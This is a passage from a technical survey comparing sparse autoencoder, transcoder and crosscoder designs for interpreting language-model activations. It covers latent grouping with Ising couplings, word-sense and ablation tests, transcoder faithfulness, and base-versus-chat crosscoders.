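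### Regrouping latents by when they fire

If a curve is spread over many latents, someone who reads them one at a time sees only fragments. To put the fragments together, the team looks at which latents are active on the same inputs. It sets $s_i = 1$ when latent $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ when it is not, and then fits an Ising model, a tool from the physics of magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

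The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents after the model has accounted for all the others. It is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they avoid each other. With only two latents,

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{p_{++}\,p_{--}}{p_{+-}\,p_{-+}}$$

where $p_{++}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, $p_{+-}$ the share on which only the first is, and so on. Suppose each latent is active on 10% of inputs:

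| Relation | Both active | Correlation | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Capturing a curve together | 9.9% | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| Tiles that almost never overlap | 0.01% | −0.11 | −1.2 |

Ordinary correlation barely detects the relationship between the two tiles, because both latents are inactive on most inputs, but their coupling is clearly negative. The team therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the signs, and then uses the signs within each group to identify the regime. They are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. Mixed signs make groups harder to find, so dilution, the regime the team found in Llama, is also the hardest to undo.

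Two latents can have a strong negative coupling without sharing a curve. Latents for French and German text, for example, would also rarely activate together. The team therefore checks whether a group's activations vary along only a few dimensions before treating the group as a manifold.

Similarity between decoder directions is a less reliable way to tell which latents belong together. Two latents that together capture a circle can have perpendicular decoder directions, with a cosine of 0. With 24 tiles, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97, but tiles a quarter of the way round have a cosine of 0 and opposite tiles have a cosine of −1. The team tested five measures of similarity on three latents each for days, colours and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional firing probability (the probability that one latent fires when another does) separated the three concepts best. Decoder cosine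 and the correlation of activations failed to separate them.

An earlier paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), did find circles using decoder directions. It clustered latents by cosine similarity and reconstructed activation vectors from one cluster at a time, which revealed circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. This is compatible with Goodfire's result if the latents tile each circle densely. One of the paper's clustering methods links every pair of latents whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster, so a chain of close neighbours can join opposite sides of a circle. Goodfire's test put decoder similarity at a disadvantage because it used only three latents per concept, and three latents spaced evenly around a circle have pairwise cosines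 of −0.5 and form no chain.

The team applied the full Ising procedure to only one autoencoder, a BatchTopK model with 32,768 latents and $k = 64$, so it is unknown whether another design would be easier to regroup. The procedure recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty about scientific measurements. The team calls such regrouping a workaround until autoencoders can learn curves as units.

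Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tried to build such autoencoders. Each unit is a block of several directions that switch on together, with activations of either sign. On synthetic sums of curves and single directions, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of a concept's variance on average, compared with about 53% for TopK. Much of this gap comes from the size of the unit, since a TopK unit is a single direction, which can explain at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle.

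All three block designs recovered the curves well, although two select blocks with a top-$k$ rule and the third uses a penalty that shrinks blocks as L1 shrinks latents. In InceptionV1, an image model, TopK latents from earlier work each covered a narrow range of curve orientations, while one block selected by a top-$k$ rule covered them all. A top-$k$ rule therefore does not by itself cause tiling. Limiting each latent to one non-negative direction seems to matter more.

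## Word senses and single-word latents: activation function or training recipe

Two studies compare activation functions on real text using words, which are clearer targets than curves. Nobody knows how many latents a curve should have, so it is hard to say that one design divides it better than another. In contrast, lexicographers have already listed the senses of "space", and a latent that responds only to "Manhattan" is easy to interpret.

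### Pairs of sentences that share a word

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) uses sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a public dataset. The two sentences in each pair share a word, and a label records whether it has the same meaning in both. For example, "space" has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts and one about the gap between someone's teeth. The study used 1,112 pairs, half of them with matching meanings, and kept only words that GPT-2 Small's tokenizer encodes as a single token.

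For each sentence, they found the latent with the highest activation on the shared word. Ideally, this top latent is the same in both sentences if and only if the word has the same meaning in both.

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Different top latents | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

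Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top latent. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that have the same meaning. True negatives do not appear in either formula, so F1 favours autoencoders that reuse latents. An autoencoder whose top latent never changed would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667 without distinguishing any senses. An autoencoder that picked top latents at random would have an F1 of almost zero, although both autoencoders would classify half the pairs correctly.

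Some top latents do correspond to the sense of a word. The team multiplied these latents' decoder directions by GPT-2's output weights to see which tokens each latent makes more likely. For "space", the tokens included "flight" and "gravity" in the astronaut sentence, and "Layout" and "vacated" in the sentence about teeth.

### ReLU's lead in F1

Minegishi and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder designs at layers 4 and 6 of GPT-2 Small, using 24,576 latents in their standard set-up. They trained JumpReLU with two initial thresholds and TopK with three values of $k$.

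| Design | L0 | Recall, layer 4 | F1, layer 4 | F1, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.903 | 0.762 | 0.751 |
| JumpReLU, from 0.001 | 729 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| JumpReLU, from 0.0001 | 831 | 0.980 | 0.659 | 0.614 |
| TopK, $k = 384$ | 383 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.599 |
| TopK, $k = 192$ | 190 | 0.754 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| TopK, $k = 96$ | 96 | 0.881 | 0.649 | 0.620 |

The team ranks ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third. ReLU leads at both layers, but at layer 6 TopK with $k = 192$ beats both JumpReLU autoencoders. ReLU is also the only design that scores above 0.667, the F1 of an autoencoder whose top latent never changes. JumpReLU comes close to this behavior. With a starting threshold of 0.001, it had the same top latent in 99.5% of same-meaning pairs at layer 4, and its precision of 0.50 implies that it did so in about the same share of different-meaning pairs.

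Lowering $k$ raised TopK's recall at both layers but had no consistent effect on F1. At layer 4, precision fell from 0.69 at $k = 384$ to 0.53 at $k = 96$ as recall rose. Which design separates senses better depends on the layer. The scores imply that at layer 4, TopK with $k = 384$ had different top latents in about 73% of the different-meaning pairs, compared with 53% for ReLU. At layer 6, the figures are about 34% for TopK and 65% for ReLU.

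The test also cannot detect a direct effect of the activation function. Given the same pre-activations, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK have the same top latent, as long as its score is above the JumpReLU threshold. Changing $k$ in a trained autoencoder would not change the top latent either. All the differences in the table must therefore come from the weights each design learned in training.

The comparison did not match L0, which alone could have affected the weights, as the synthetic experiments with correlated concepts showed. With ReLU's weights, JumpReLU would have had an L0 of at most 531, because a positive threshold can only switch latents off. Its L0 was 729 or more, which suggests that its sparsity penalty was weaker in practice. At an L0 of 831, it had more active latents than GPT-2 Small has dimensions (768), so its code was hardly sparse.

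Other training choices affected the results. For ReLU at layer 4, accuracy on the sentence pairs rose from 0.60 to 0.67 when the dictionary grew from 8 to 64 times the number of dimensions. By default, the team trained on text from Word-in-Context. Training on general web text instead raised recall and lowered precision.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. For example, it could respond to the word in all its senses, while weaker latents distinguish those senses. A JumpReLU autoencoder might therefore represent both senses of "space" and still fail the test.

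The team also scored public autoencoders. A ReLU autoencoder for GPT-2 Small had an F1 of 0.73, and a JumpReLU autoencoder from Gemma Scope had an F1 of 0.60. The two were trained on different language models, so the gap is weak evidence about activation functions.

### Removing a single-word latent

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared public autoencoders by removing latents and observing the effect. They studied latents tied to one token, because the token makes it easy to find the corresponding latent in another dictionary. They compared each decoder direction with the language model's input token embeddings and selected a latent if its closest token had a cosine above 0.2 and was much closer than the runner-up.

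To remove latent $i$, the team subtracts its contribution from the activation vector and runs the rest of the model:

$$x' = x - f_i\,d_i, \qquad \Delta\text{logit} = \text{logit}_{x'}(t) - \text{logit}_{x}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the latent's token, and the logit is the score the model gives that token before it turns scores into probabilities. A negative result means removing the latent made the token less likely. The team averages the result over all positions where the latent was active in 4,096 passages of web text, and also records how far the token falls in the ranking of the whole vocabulary. For comparison, it removes random latents with similar activations.

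The score depends on how a dictionary splits a token's direction among its latents. If one latent supplies the whole direction at strength 4, removing it deletes the entire contribution, but if two latents supply 2 each, removing one deletes only half. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a word equally well and get different scores.

In 178 of 208 layers, removing single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the random latents did. The families differed more on two other measures. The first is whether a token "recovers", meaning that its rank, as read out at the same layer, stays within twice its previous value or within the top five. The second is the number of layers where a removal significantly changed the readout at some later layer.

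| Family | Language model | Tokens that recover | Layers with later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | Gemma 2 2B | 71% | 25 of 26 |
| Community BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | Gemma 3 1B | 91% | 24 of 26 |
| Community BatchTopK | Gemma 3 1B | 68% | 24 of 25 |
| Llama Scope (TopK, converted) | Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 10 of 32 |
| Llama Scope (TopK, converted) | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 96% | 11 of 32 |

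The team describes Llama Scope's latents as locally redundant, meaning other latents compensate when one is removed. But removing a latent lowered the logit by a median of 0.37 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.002 for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B. A token far ahead of the others can keep its rank even after a large drop in its logit. The study also didn't test Llama Scope and Gemma Scope on the same language model, so the difference could come from the models.

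### The controlled comparison and its reversal

Cho and colleagues compared Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK autoencoders on the same models. They found 627 cases in which both had a latent for the same token at the same layer. Removing the BatchTopK latent lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope latent (p = 0.004). Competition between latents may make each one more important, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the BatchTopK dictionaries were also twice as wide and at least one of them used a fixed threshold after training, like JumpReLU.

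To isolate the activation function, the team compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders that a single developer had trained on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. All had 18,432 latents, and none constrained the length of its decoder directions. The effect reversed. Over 142 matched tokens, removing a JumpReLU latent lowered the token's rank by 311 places on average, compared with 200 for TopK (p = 0.036). The rank-biserial correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means that removing the JumpReLU latent lowered the rank more in every pair.

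The effect is modest, and the two comparisons are not exact mirror images, because one used BatchTopK at many layers and the other used TopK at a single layer. The controlled comparison may also have left L0 unmatched. The developer's TopK autoencoders had $k$ of 25, 50, 75 and 100, while chanind, in *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, lists the JumpReLU ones at 14, 26 and 95. The paper gives $k = 25$ for the TopK side of the comparison but does not say which JumpReLU setting supplied the 142 pairs. A separate analysis of the developer's autoencoders shows how much L0 matters:

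| Design | L0 | Average change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25 | −0.152 |
| TopK | 50 | −0.094 |
| TopK | 75 | −0.060 |
| TopK | 100 | −0.036 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 |

At an L0 of about 25, removing a TopK latent did almost four times as much damage as removing a JumpReLU latent, but near 100 it did slightly less, so the answer by this measure depends on L0. At three of the four TopK settings, including $k = 25$, removing a latent did more damage than it did in any of the JumpReLU autoencoders, contrary to the result for rank. A small $k$ may cause TopK to put more of a word's direction into a single latent, as in absorption, but the study did not test this explanation.

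### One activation function, two recipes

Cho and colleagues found a larger gap between two sets of JumpReLU autoencoders at layer 1, the developer's and Gemma Scope's. The median damage was 2.06 for the developer's latents and 0.51 for Gemma Scope's, on a base-2 logarithmic scale (p = 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵). If the scale measures change in rank, the token's rank number became about 4.2 times as large with the developer's latents and 1.4 times as large with Gemma Scope's. The training recipe can therefore matter a great deal even with the same activation function, although these autoencoders also differed slightly in width and may have differed in L0.

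The team's leading explanation is the length of the decoder directions. Lieberum and colleagues reset every direction in Gemma Scope to length 1 after each training step, while the developer's autoencoders had no such constraint. Longer directions need not have a larger effect, because smaller activations can offset them. But the developer's autoencoders are tied, so each latent uses the same vector to read and to write. If that vector has length $c$, the latent's contribution grows with $c^2$, so a length of 1.4 instead of 1 roughly doubles what is lost when the latent is removed. Training autoencoders with and without the constraint could test this explanation, but the study did not include that experiment.

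The amount of training data is another possible cause. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* trained BatchTopK autoencoders of the same design for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data. The share of latents that matched one in the 500-million-token run was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU autoencoders, the share rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. In two of the three matched pairs the paper shows, both latents have the same index, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights. If so, independent runs would probably agree less.

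Conversion after training may matter too, since Llama Scope switched from TopK to JumpReLU thresholds after training. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), replacing TopK with a fixed threshold lowered explained variance only from 0.858 to 0.851, and the same change raised it by 0.001 for BatchTopK. Conversion therefore seems to harm reconstruction little, but it can still affect which inputs activate a latent. Cho's team blames conversion for their activation-based search finding almost no single-token latents in Llama Scope, so they searched by decoder direction instead.

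These differences seem to affect some kinds of words more than others. Cho and colleagues compared Gemma Scope with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B and found that removing a latent affected a similar number of later layers in both for 93% of pairs involving code and mathematics, but for only 29% of pairs involving function words. At layer 22, removing the latent for "al" lowered the logit by 0.38 in Gemma Scope and by 2.72 in BatchTopK. The two latents may also cover different inputs, since automatic explanations describe the Gemma Scope latent as responding to the word "et" and the BatchTopK one to the abbreviation "et al."

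A better test would use autoencoders trained with the same recipe, such as Karvonen and colleagues' seven designs. Cho's team used these only to count single-token latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Five of the designs had 150 to 162 such latents out of 16,384, which the team took as evidence that the activation function hardly affects how common they are. But the search covers only the 1% of latents that most clearly favour one token, so it could find at most 164 in any design. Removing latents from these autoencoders at equal L0 would test the activation function more directly.

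## Transcoders and autoencoders on a network with known neurons

Nearly every design so far has been trained to reconstruct an activation vector from that same vector. A transcoder instead predicts a layer's output from its input, and the rest of the design can stay the same. Comparing the two can therefore show how much a dictionary depends on its training target. One recent language model allows a direct check because its builders know which units its layers use.

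### Seeing the trigger or only the result

Let an MLP layer read the vector $x$ and write $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. An autoencoder trained on the layer's output and a transcoder for the same layer minimise

$$L_{SAE} = \lVert y - W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\,y + b_{enc}) - b_{dec} \rVert^2$$

$$L_{TC} = \lVert y - W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) - b_{dec} \rVert^2$$

plus whatever sparsity penalty the design uses. Both decoders write to the same space. The encoders differ, because the transcoder's encoder sees what triggers the computation and the autoencoder's sees only the result.

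Suppose the layer reads a number $t$ that is 1 for "scorching", −1 for "freezing" and 0 for "mild". One neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ and writes it along the direction (1, 0). Another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ and writes it along (0.96, 0.28). The two directions are nearly the same because both words suggest extreme weather.

| Word | Input | Output | Autoencoder with one latent | Transcoder with two latents |
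|---|---|---|---|---|
| "scorching" | 1 | (1, 0) | active at 0.99 | first active at 1 |
| "freezing" | −1 | (0.96, 0.28) | active at 0.99 | second active at 1 |
| "mild" | 0 | (0, 0) | inactive | both inactive |

The autoencoder's latent points halfway between the two outputs and misses only 2% of their squared length. A second latent would remove that error, but training may reduce the total loss more by using it for an unrelated concept. A ReLU or JumpReLU transcoder can't merge the two words with so little error, because each of its latents is active on a half-space of inputs. Any half-space that contains 1 and −1 also contains 0, so a merged latent would fire on "mild" too. If the two neurons wrote exactly the same vector, no autoencoder of any width could distinguish the words, because its encoder would receive identical inputs.

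This extra information comes with a harder task for the transcoder. It has to approximate the layer's non-linearity with one linear score per latent, while the autoencoder takes the result of that non-linearity as input. In Gemma and Llama models, each MLP neuron multiplies two scores together, and a single linear score can only approximate the product.

### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

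To find out which method comes closer to a layer's real units, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active ones for each token:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x)), \qquad K = 8$$

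The output is therefore a sum of at most eight columns of $V_{out}$ with non-negative weights, which is the structure that sparse autoencoders assume. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages that activated it from passages that did not with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same language-modelling loss. For example, one neuron in layer 2 fires on the moral at the end of a story, in phrases such as "learned a lesson".

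The team trained a TopK transcoder and a TopK autoencoder on layer 2, each with 8,192 latents and $K = 8$, to match the layer. They then found the decoder direction closest to each neuron's true output vector and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The normalised squared error was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the autoencoder. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24.

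They repeated the comparison with other values of $K$ and other designs, using three seeds each:

| Design | Error, transcoder | Error, autoencoder | Cosine, transcoder | Cosine, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K = 8$ | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, $K = 4$ | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, $K = 16$ | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, $K = 8$ | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
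| Matryoshka, $K = 8$ | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The training target mattered much more than the choice between TopK and BatchTopK. Switching from the autoencoder to the transcoder under TopK raised the cosine by 0.245. Switching from TopK to BatchTopK lowered it by 0.008 for the transcoder and 0.053 for the autoencoder. Matryoshka training gave the worst recovery in the table, although it gave the best on SynthSAEBench, where most concepts belonged to trees, a structure that was not imposed on these neurons.

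Even the transcoder recovered the layer only partly. Copying the layer's weights would have given an error of zero, but the transcoder's encoder directions had an average cosine of only 0.564 with the neurons' true input vectors. A dictionary can therefore differ a good deal from the layer's own and still have an error of about 1%.

### Why the transcoder came closer

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the stronger constraint on the transcoder. An autoencoder can use any directions that rebuild the outputs well, whether or not the layer uses them. A transcoder must also learn which inputs lead to which outputs, which rules out many wrong dictionaries that would still rebuild the outputs well. They note that the autoencoder had the easier optimisation problem, since it receives its target as input, and that it could have learned the true output vectors as its dictionary.

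The right decoder is not enough, however, because the encoder also has to identify which eight neurons produced a given output. Suppose the output vectors have random directions, eight neurons are active at strength 1, and the encoder scores each latent by its dot product with the output. Chance overlap alone would give the highest-scoring of the roughly 8,000 inactive latents a score of about 0.7. A neuron active at half strength would usually be displaced by one of these latents. A trained encoder can reduce the interference, but it still computes only one linear score per latent. The transcoder avoids the problem because it takes the same input vector as the neurons. So a perfect solution was available to the transcoder but probably not to the autoencoder, and this difference, rather than faithfulness, could account for some of the gap.

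In the last four rows of the table, the transcoder's selection rule or training loss no longer matches the layer's, yet its cosine is at least 1.5 times the autoencoder's. The team uses these rows to answer a related objection, that the transcoder does better only because it has the same form as the layer. They conclude that approximating a computation does differ from reconstructing a representation.

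These variations are mild, though, because every transcoder in the table still has one linear score per latent and as many latents as the layer has neurons. The BatchTopK version's error was almost the same as the TopK version's, so the change of rule can't have made the task much harder. A harder test would use a layer that a transcoder cannot copy. In a separate experiment, the team compressed layer 2 into 1,024 ordinary neurons, each mixing roughly 150 of the original neurons, with no limit on how many could be active. Training both methods on this compressed layer and comparing their latents with the original 8,192 neurons would come closer to the situation in ordinary language models.

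### Skip transcoders and other comparisons on ordinary models

The true units of a language model aren't known, so researchers have compared transcoders and autoencoders by how well people can interpret the latents and by how much worse the model performs when the reconstruction replaces the layer's output. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues found that ReLU transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on the second test, at equal sparsity, in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models. They tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage.

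They also rated 50 latents of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. For this test, the autoencoder was trained on the layer's input, so both encoders received the same vectors. The rater found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents. Of those, 6 transcoder latents and 16 autoencoder latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. This small sample suggests that the training target can change how latents group inputs even when the encoders have the same input. An autoencoder on the input has to reproduce the identity of the current token, while a transcoder needs it only where it affects the layer's output.

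Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained TopK versions and added a third design, the skip transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

The matrix $W_{skip}$ handles the linear part of the layer, which can change the latents that the rest of the transcoder needs. Suppose a layer outputs $4t$ for positive $t$ and $2t$ for negative $t$. A plain transcoder needs one latent for each sign. With $W_{skip} = 2$, the remainder is $2t$ for positive $t$ and zero otherwise, so the transcoder needs only one latent, which doesn't fire on negative inputs.

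The table gives the percentage by which each method raised the language model's loss.

| Language model | $k$ | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

In the experiments where Paulo and colleagues tested all three, the plain transcoder did worse than the autoencoder and the skip transcoder did better, so the advantage in loss seems to come from the skip connection. The comparison is not entirely fair, because $W_{skip}$ is a full matrix that is not subject to the sparsity limit, and the autoencoder has no equivalent. The plain transcoder also got worse when $k$ doubled, which is odd and suggests that training had not gone well.

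Both kinds of transcoder scored higher on interpretability than autoencoders on Pythia-160M at $k = 32$. A judge model used written explanations to predict which passages would activate a latent, and it was right 70% of the time for autoencoders, 79% for transcoders and 81% for skip transcoders. These autoencoders read the layer's output, whereas the autoencoder in the blind rating read the layer's input and was rated about the same as the transcoder. Latents that read a layer's input may be easier to explain by pointing to text, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

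Paulo and colleagues found similar rates of absorption in transcoders and autoencoders, although the measurements were noisy. This is expected because absorption lets one fewer latent be active, whichever vector the encoder takes as input.

At equal L0, the Gemma Scope transcoders raised the loss of Gemma 2 2B more than autoencoders trained on the same layers' outputs, the reverse of what Dunefsky's team had found on GPT-2. The Gemma Scope developers suggested that transcoders might work less well with gated neurons, JumpReLU might help autoencoders more, training details might matter, or one of the implementations might contain an error. The Pythia results give some support to the simpler explanation that plain transcoders tend to do worse than autoencoders on this measure, while transcoders with a skip connection do better. Training a plain TopK transcoder on Gemma alongside the skip version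 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The most tightly controlled comparison outside TinyStories is in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which trained ReLU transcoders and autoencoders on FLUX.1, an image generator that processes the prompt and the image in separate streams. The transcoders and autoencoders had the same architecture and training, and differed only in the vector that the encoder reads. Across three layers and both streams, the transcoders' errors were about equal to the autoencoders' or modestly lower at the same L0. The difference was much smaller than the nearly fourfold one in the TinyStories model, where the layer had exactly the form that a transcoder can copy.

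DifFRACT describes only the transcoders' latents, such as one in a middle layer that fires on reflections in water and glass. It does not compare them with the autoencoders' latents, so we can't tell from its results whether an autoencoder on the same layer would have one latent for reflections or separate latents for different reflected objects.

### Correct outputs from a different mechanism

A transcoder's latents are supposed to describe how a layer computes its output, but a transcoder can match the layer's outputs on the training data while using a different procedure. This problem matters less for autoencoders. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, constructs a case where a transcoder learns the wrong procedure.

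The layer in this toy model outputs the absolute value of each input number, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$, while the latents for the first three numbers tilted so that they no longer fired on it. The layer does not treat $p$ differently from other inputs, but memorising it let the transcoder use one active latent instead of three, and the same reduction in active latents drives absorption.

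Suppose the extra latent adds $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ to the output. When the input is $p$, the latent's activation is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the output is correct. If the first number in the input drops to 0.5, the first three numbers in the layer's output become (0.5, 1, 1). The latent's activation also drops to 0.5, so it adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in those places. Unless the other latents activate again, the transcoder's output is wrong in the second and third places, where the layer's output did not change.

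The layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, reveals the difference. At $p$, each of the first three outputs depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder each depends on all three. Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for the mismatch:

$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{TC} \rVert_F^2$$

In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising latent and left the others only slightly tilted. Olah warns that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable in a real model, because neurons shared by many concepts add small effects to it that nobody needs to explain. Memorisation depended on how often $p$ appeared multiplied by how strongly the loss favoured sparsity, so common phrases in web text are an obvious place to look for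 it.

A single-layer transcoder has limited room to go wrong because its output must be right after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several later layers, have more room. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests cross-layer transcoders on a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps. According to a longer write-up of the experiment, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table, although the network needs the intermediate step.

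### How faithful transcoders are in real models

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for the same problem in language models. They searched 13 public transcoders for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest, but they accounted for 58% to 83% of all activations.

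These copies also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The copies alone reached the same value, while the remaining latents alone reached about 0.05. The remaining latents help reconstruct the output but show little sign of following the layer's local computation.

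Transcoder latents can still be informative. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired on its phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. The Jacobian test covers only small changes to the input, and if Olah's argument about shared neurons is right, even a good transcoder would fall short of a perfect score. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents the concepts that these latents detect.

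Starting weights had a large effect on which latents the transcoders learned. In a TopK transcoder with about 262,000 latents, the encoder directions of latents that did not copy a neuron stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine of 0.48. In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width, most live latents moved much further, although the training code also differed. When the team started the encoders at the neurons' own directions, the share of latents with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. Two transcoders with the same target can therefore predict a layer equally well but divide its inputs quite differently.

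### Latents that the two kinds have in common

Nobody seems to have counted how many latents a transcoder and an autoencoder share on the same layer. Dunefsky et al. left that comparison to future work, and the TinyStories study compared each dictionary with the neurons but didn't compare the dictionaries with each other. The usual strict test requires both encoder and decoder directions to match, so it does not apply when one encoder takes the layer's input and the other takes its output. A count would have to match latents by their decoder directions and check whether the paired latents fire on the same tokens.

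A comparison of transcoder and autoencoder latents would also need a baseline for the share of latents that repeated runs have in common. That share is low for transcoders, as it is for the autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose compared. Calculated from Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts, it is 30% for TopK transcoders with about 32,000 latents on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and only 2% for those with a million. A transcoder and an autoencoder that shared a quarter of their latents might therefore differ only slightly more than two runs of the narrower transcoder.

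The latents most likely to recur across seeds are copies of neurons. At the narrowest width, 78% of the recurring transcoder latents were copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similar pattern in autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, though with fewer copies.

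## Crosscoders on a base model and its chat version: shared or separate latents

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model to predict text, then fine-tuning it on conversations until it behaves like an assistant. To find out which concepts fine-tuning added, a researcher can train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models at once. If the researcher instead trained a separate autoencoder on each model and compared the dictionaries, many of the differences would come from the random seeds, since dictionaries differ even between two runs on the same model.

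### Sorting latents by the length of their directions

For each token, the crosscoder takes the activation vectors $h^{base}$ and $h^{chat}$ from the same layer of the two models, and computes each latent's shared activation and the two reconstructions as follows:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{base} \cdot h^{base} + e_j^{chat} \cdot h^{chat} + b_j\big)$$

$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

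If a latent is useful for only one model, its direction for the other should shrink towards zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sort latents by the relative lengths of their two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

This norm difference is 0.5 when the base and chat directions are equally long, 1 when the base direction is zero, and 0 when the chat direction is zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, classifies a latent as base-only if its norm difference is at most 0.1, shared if it is from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

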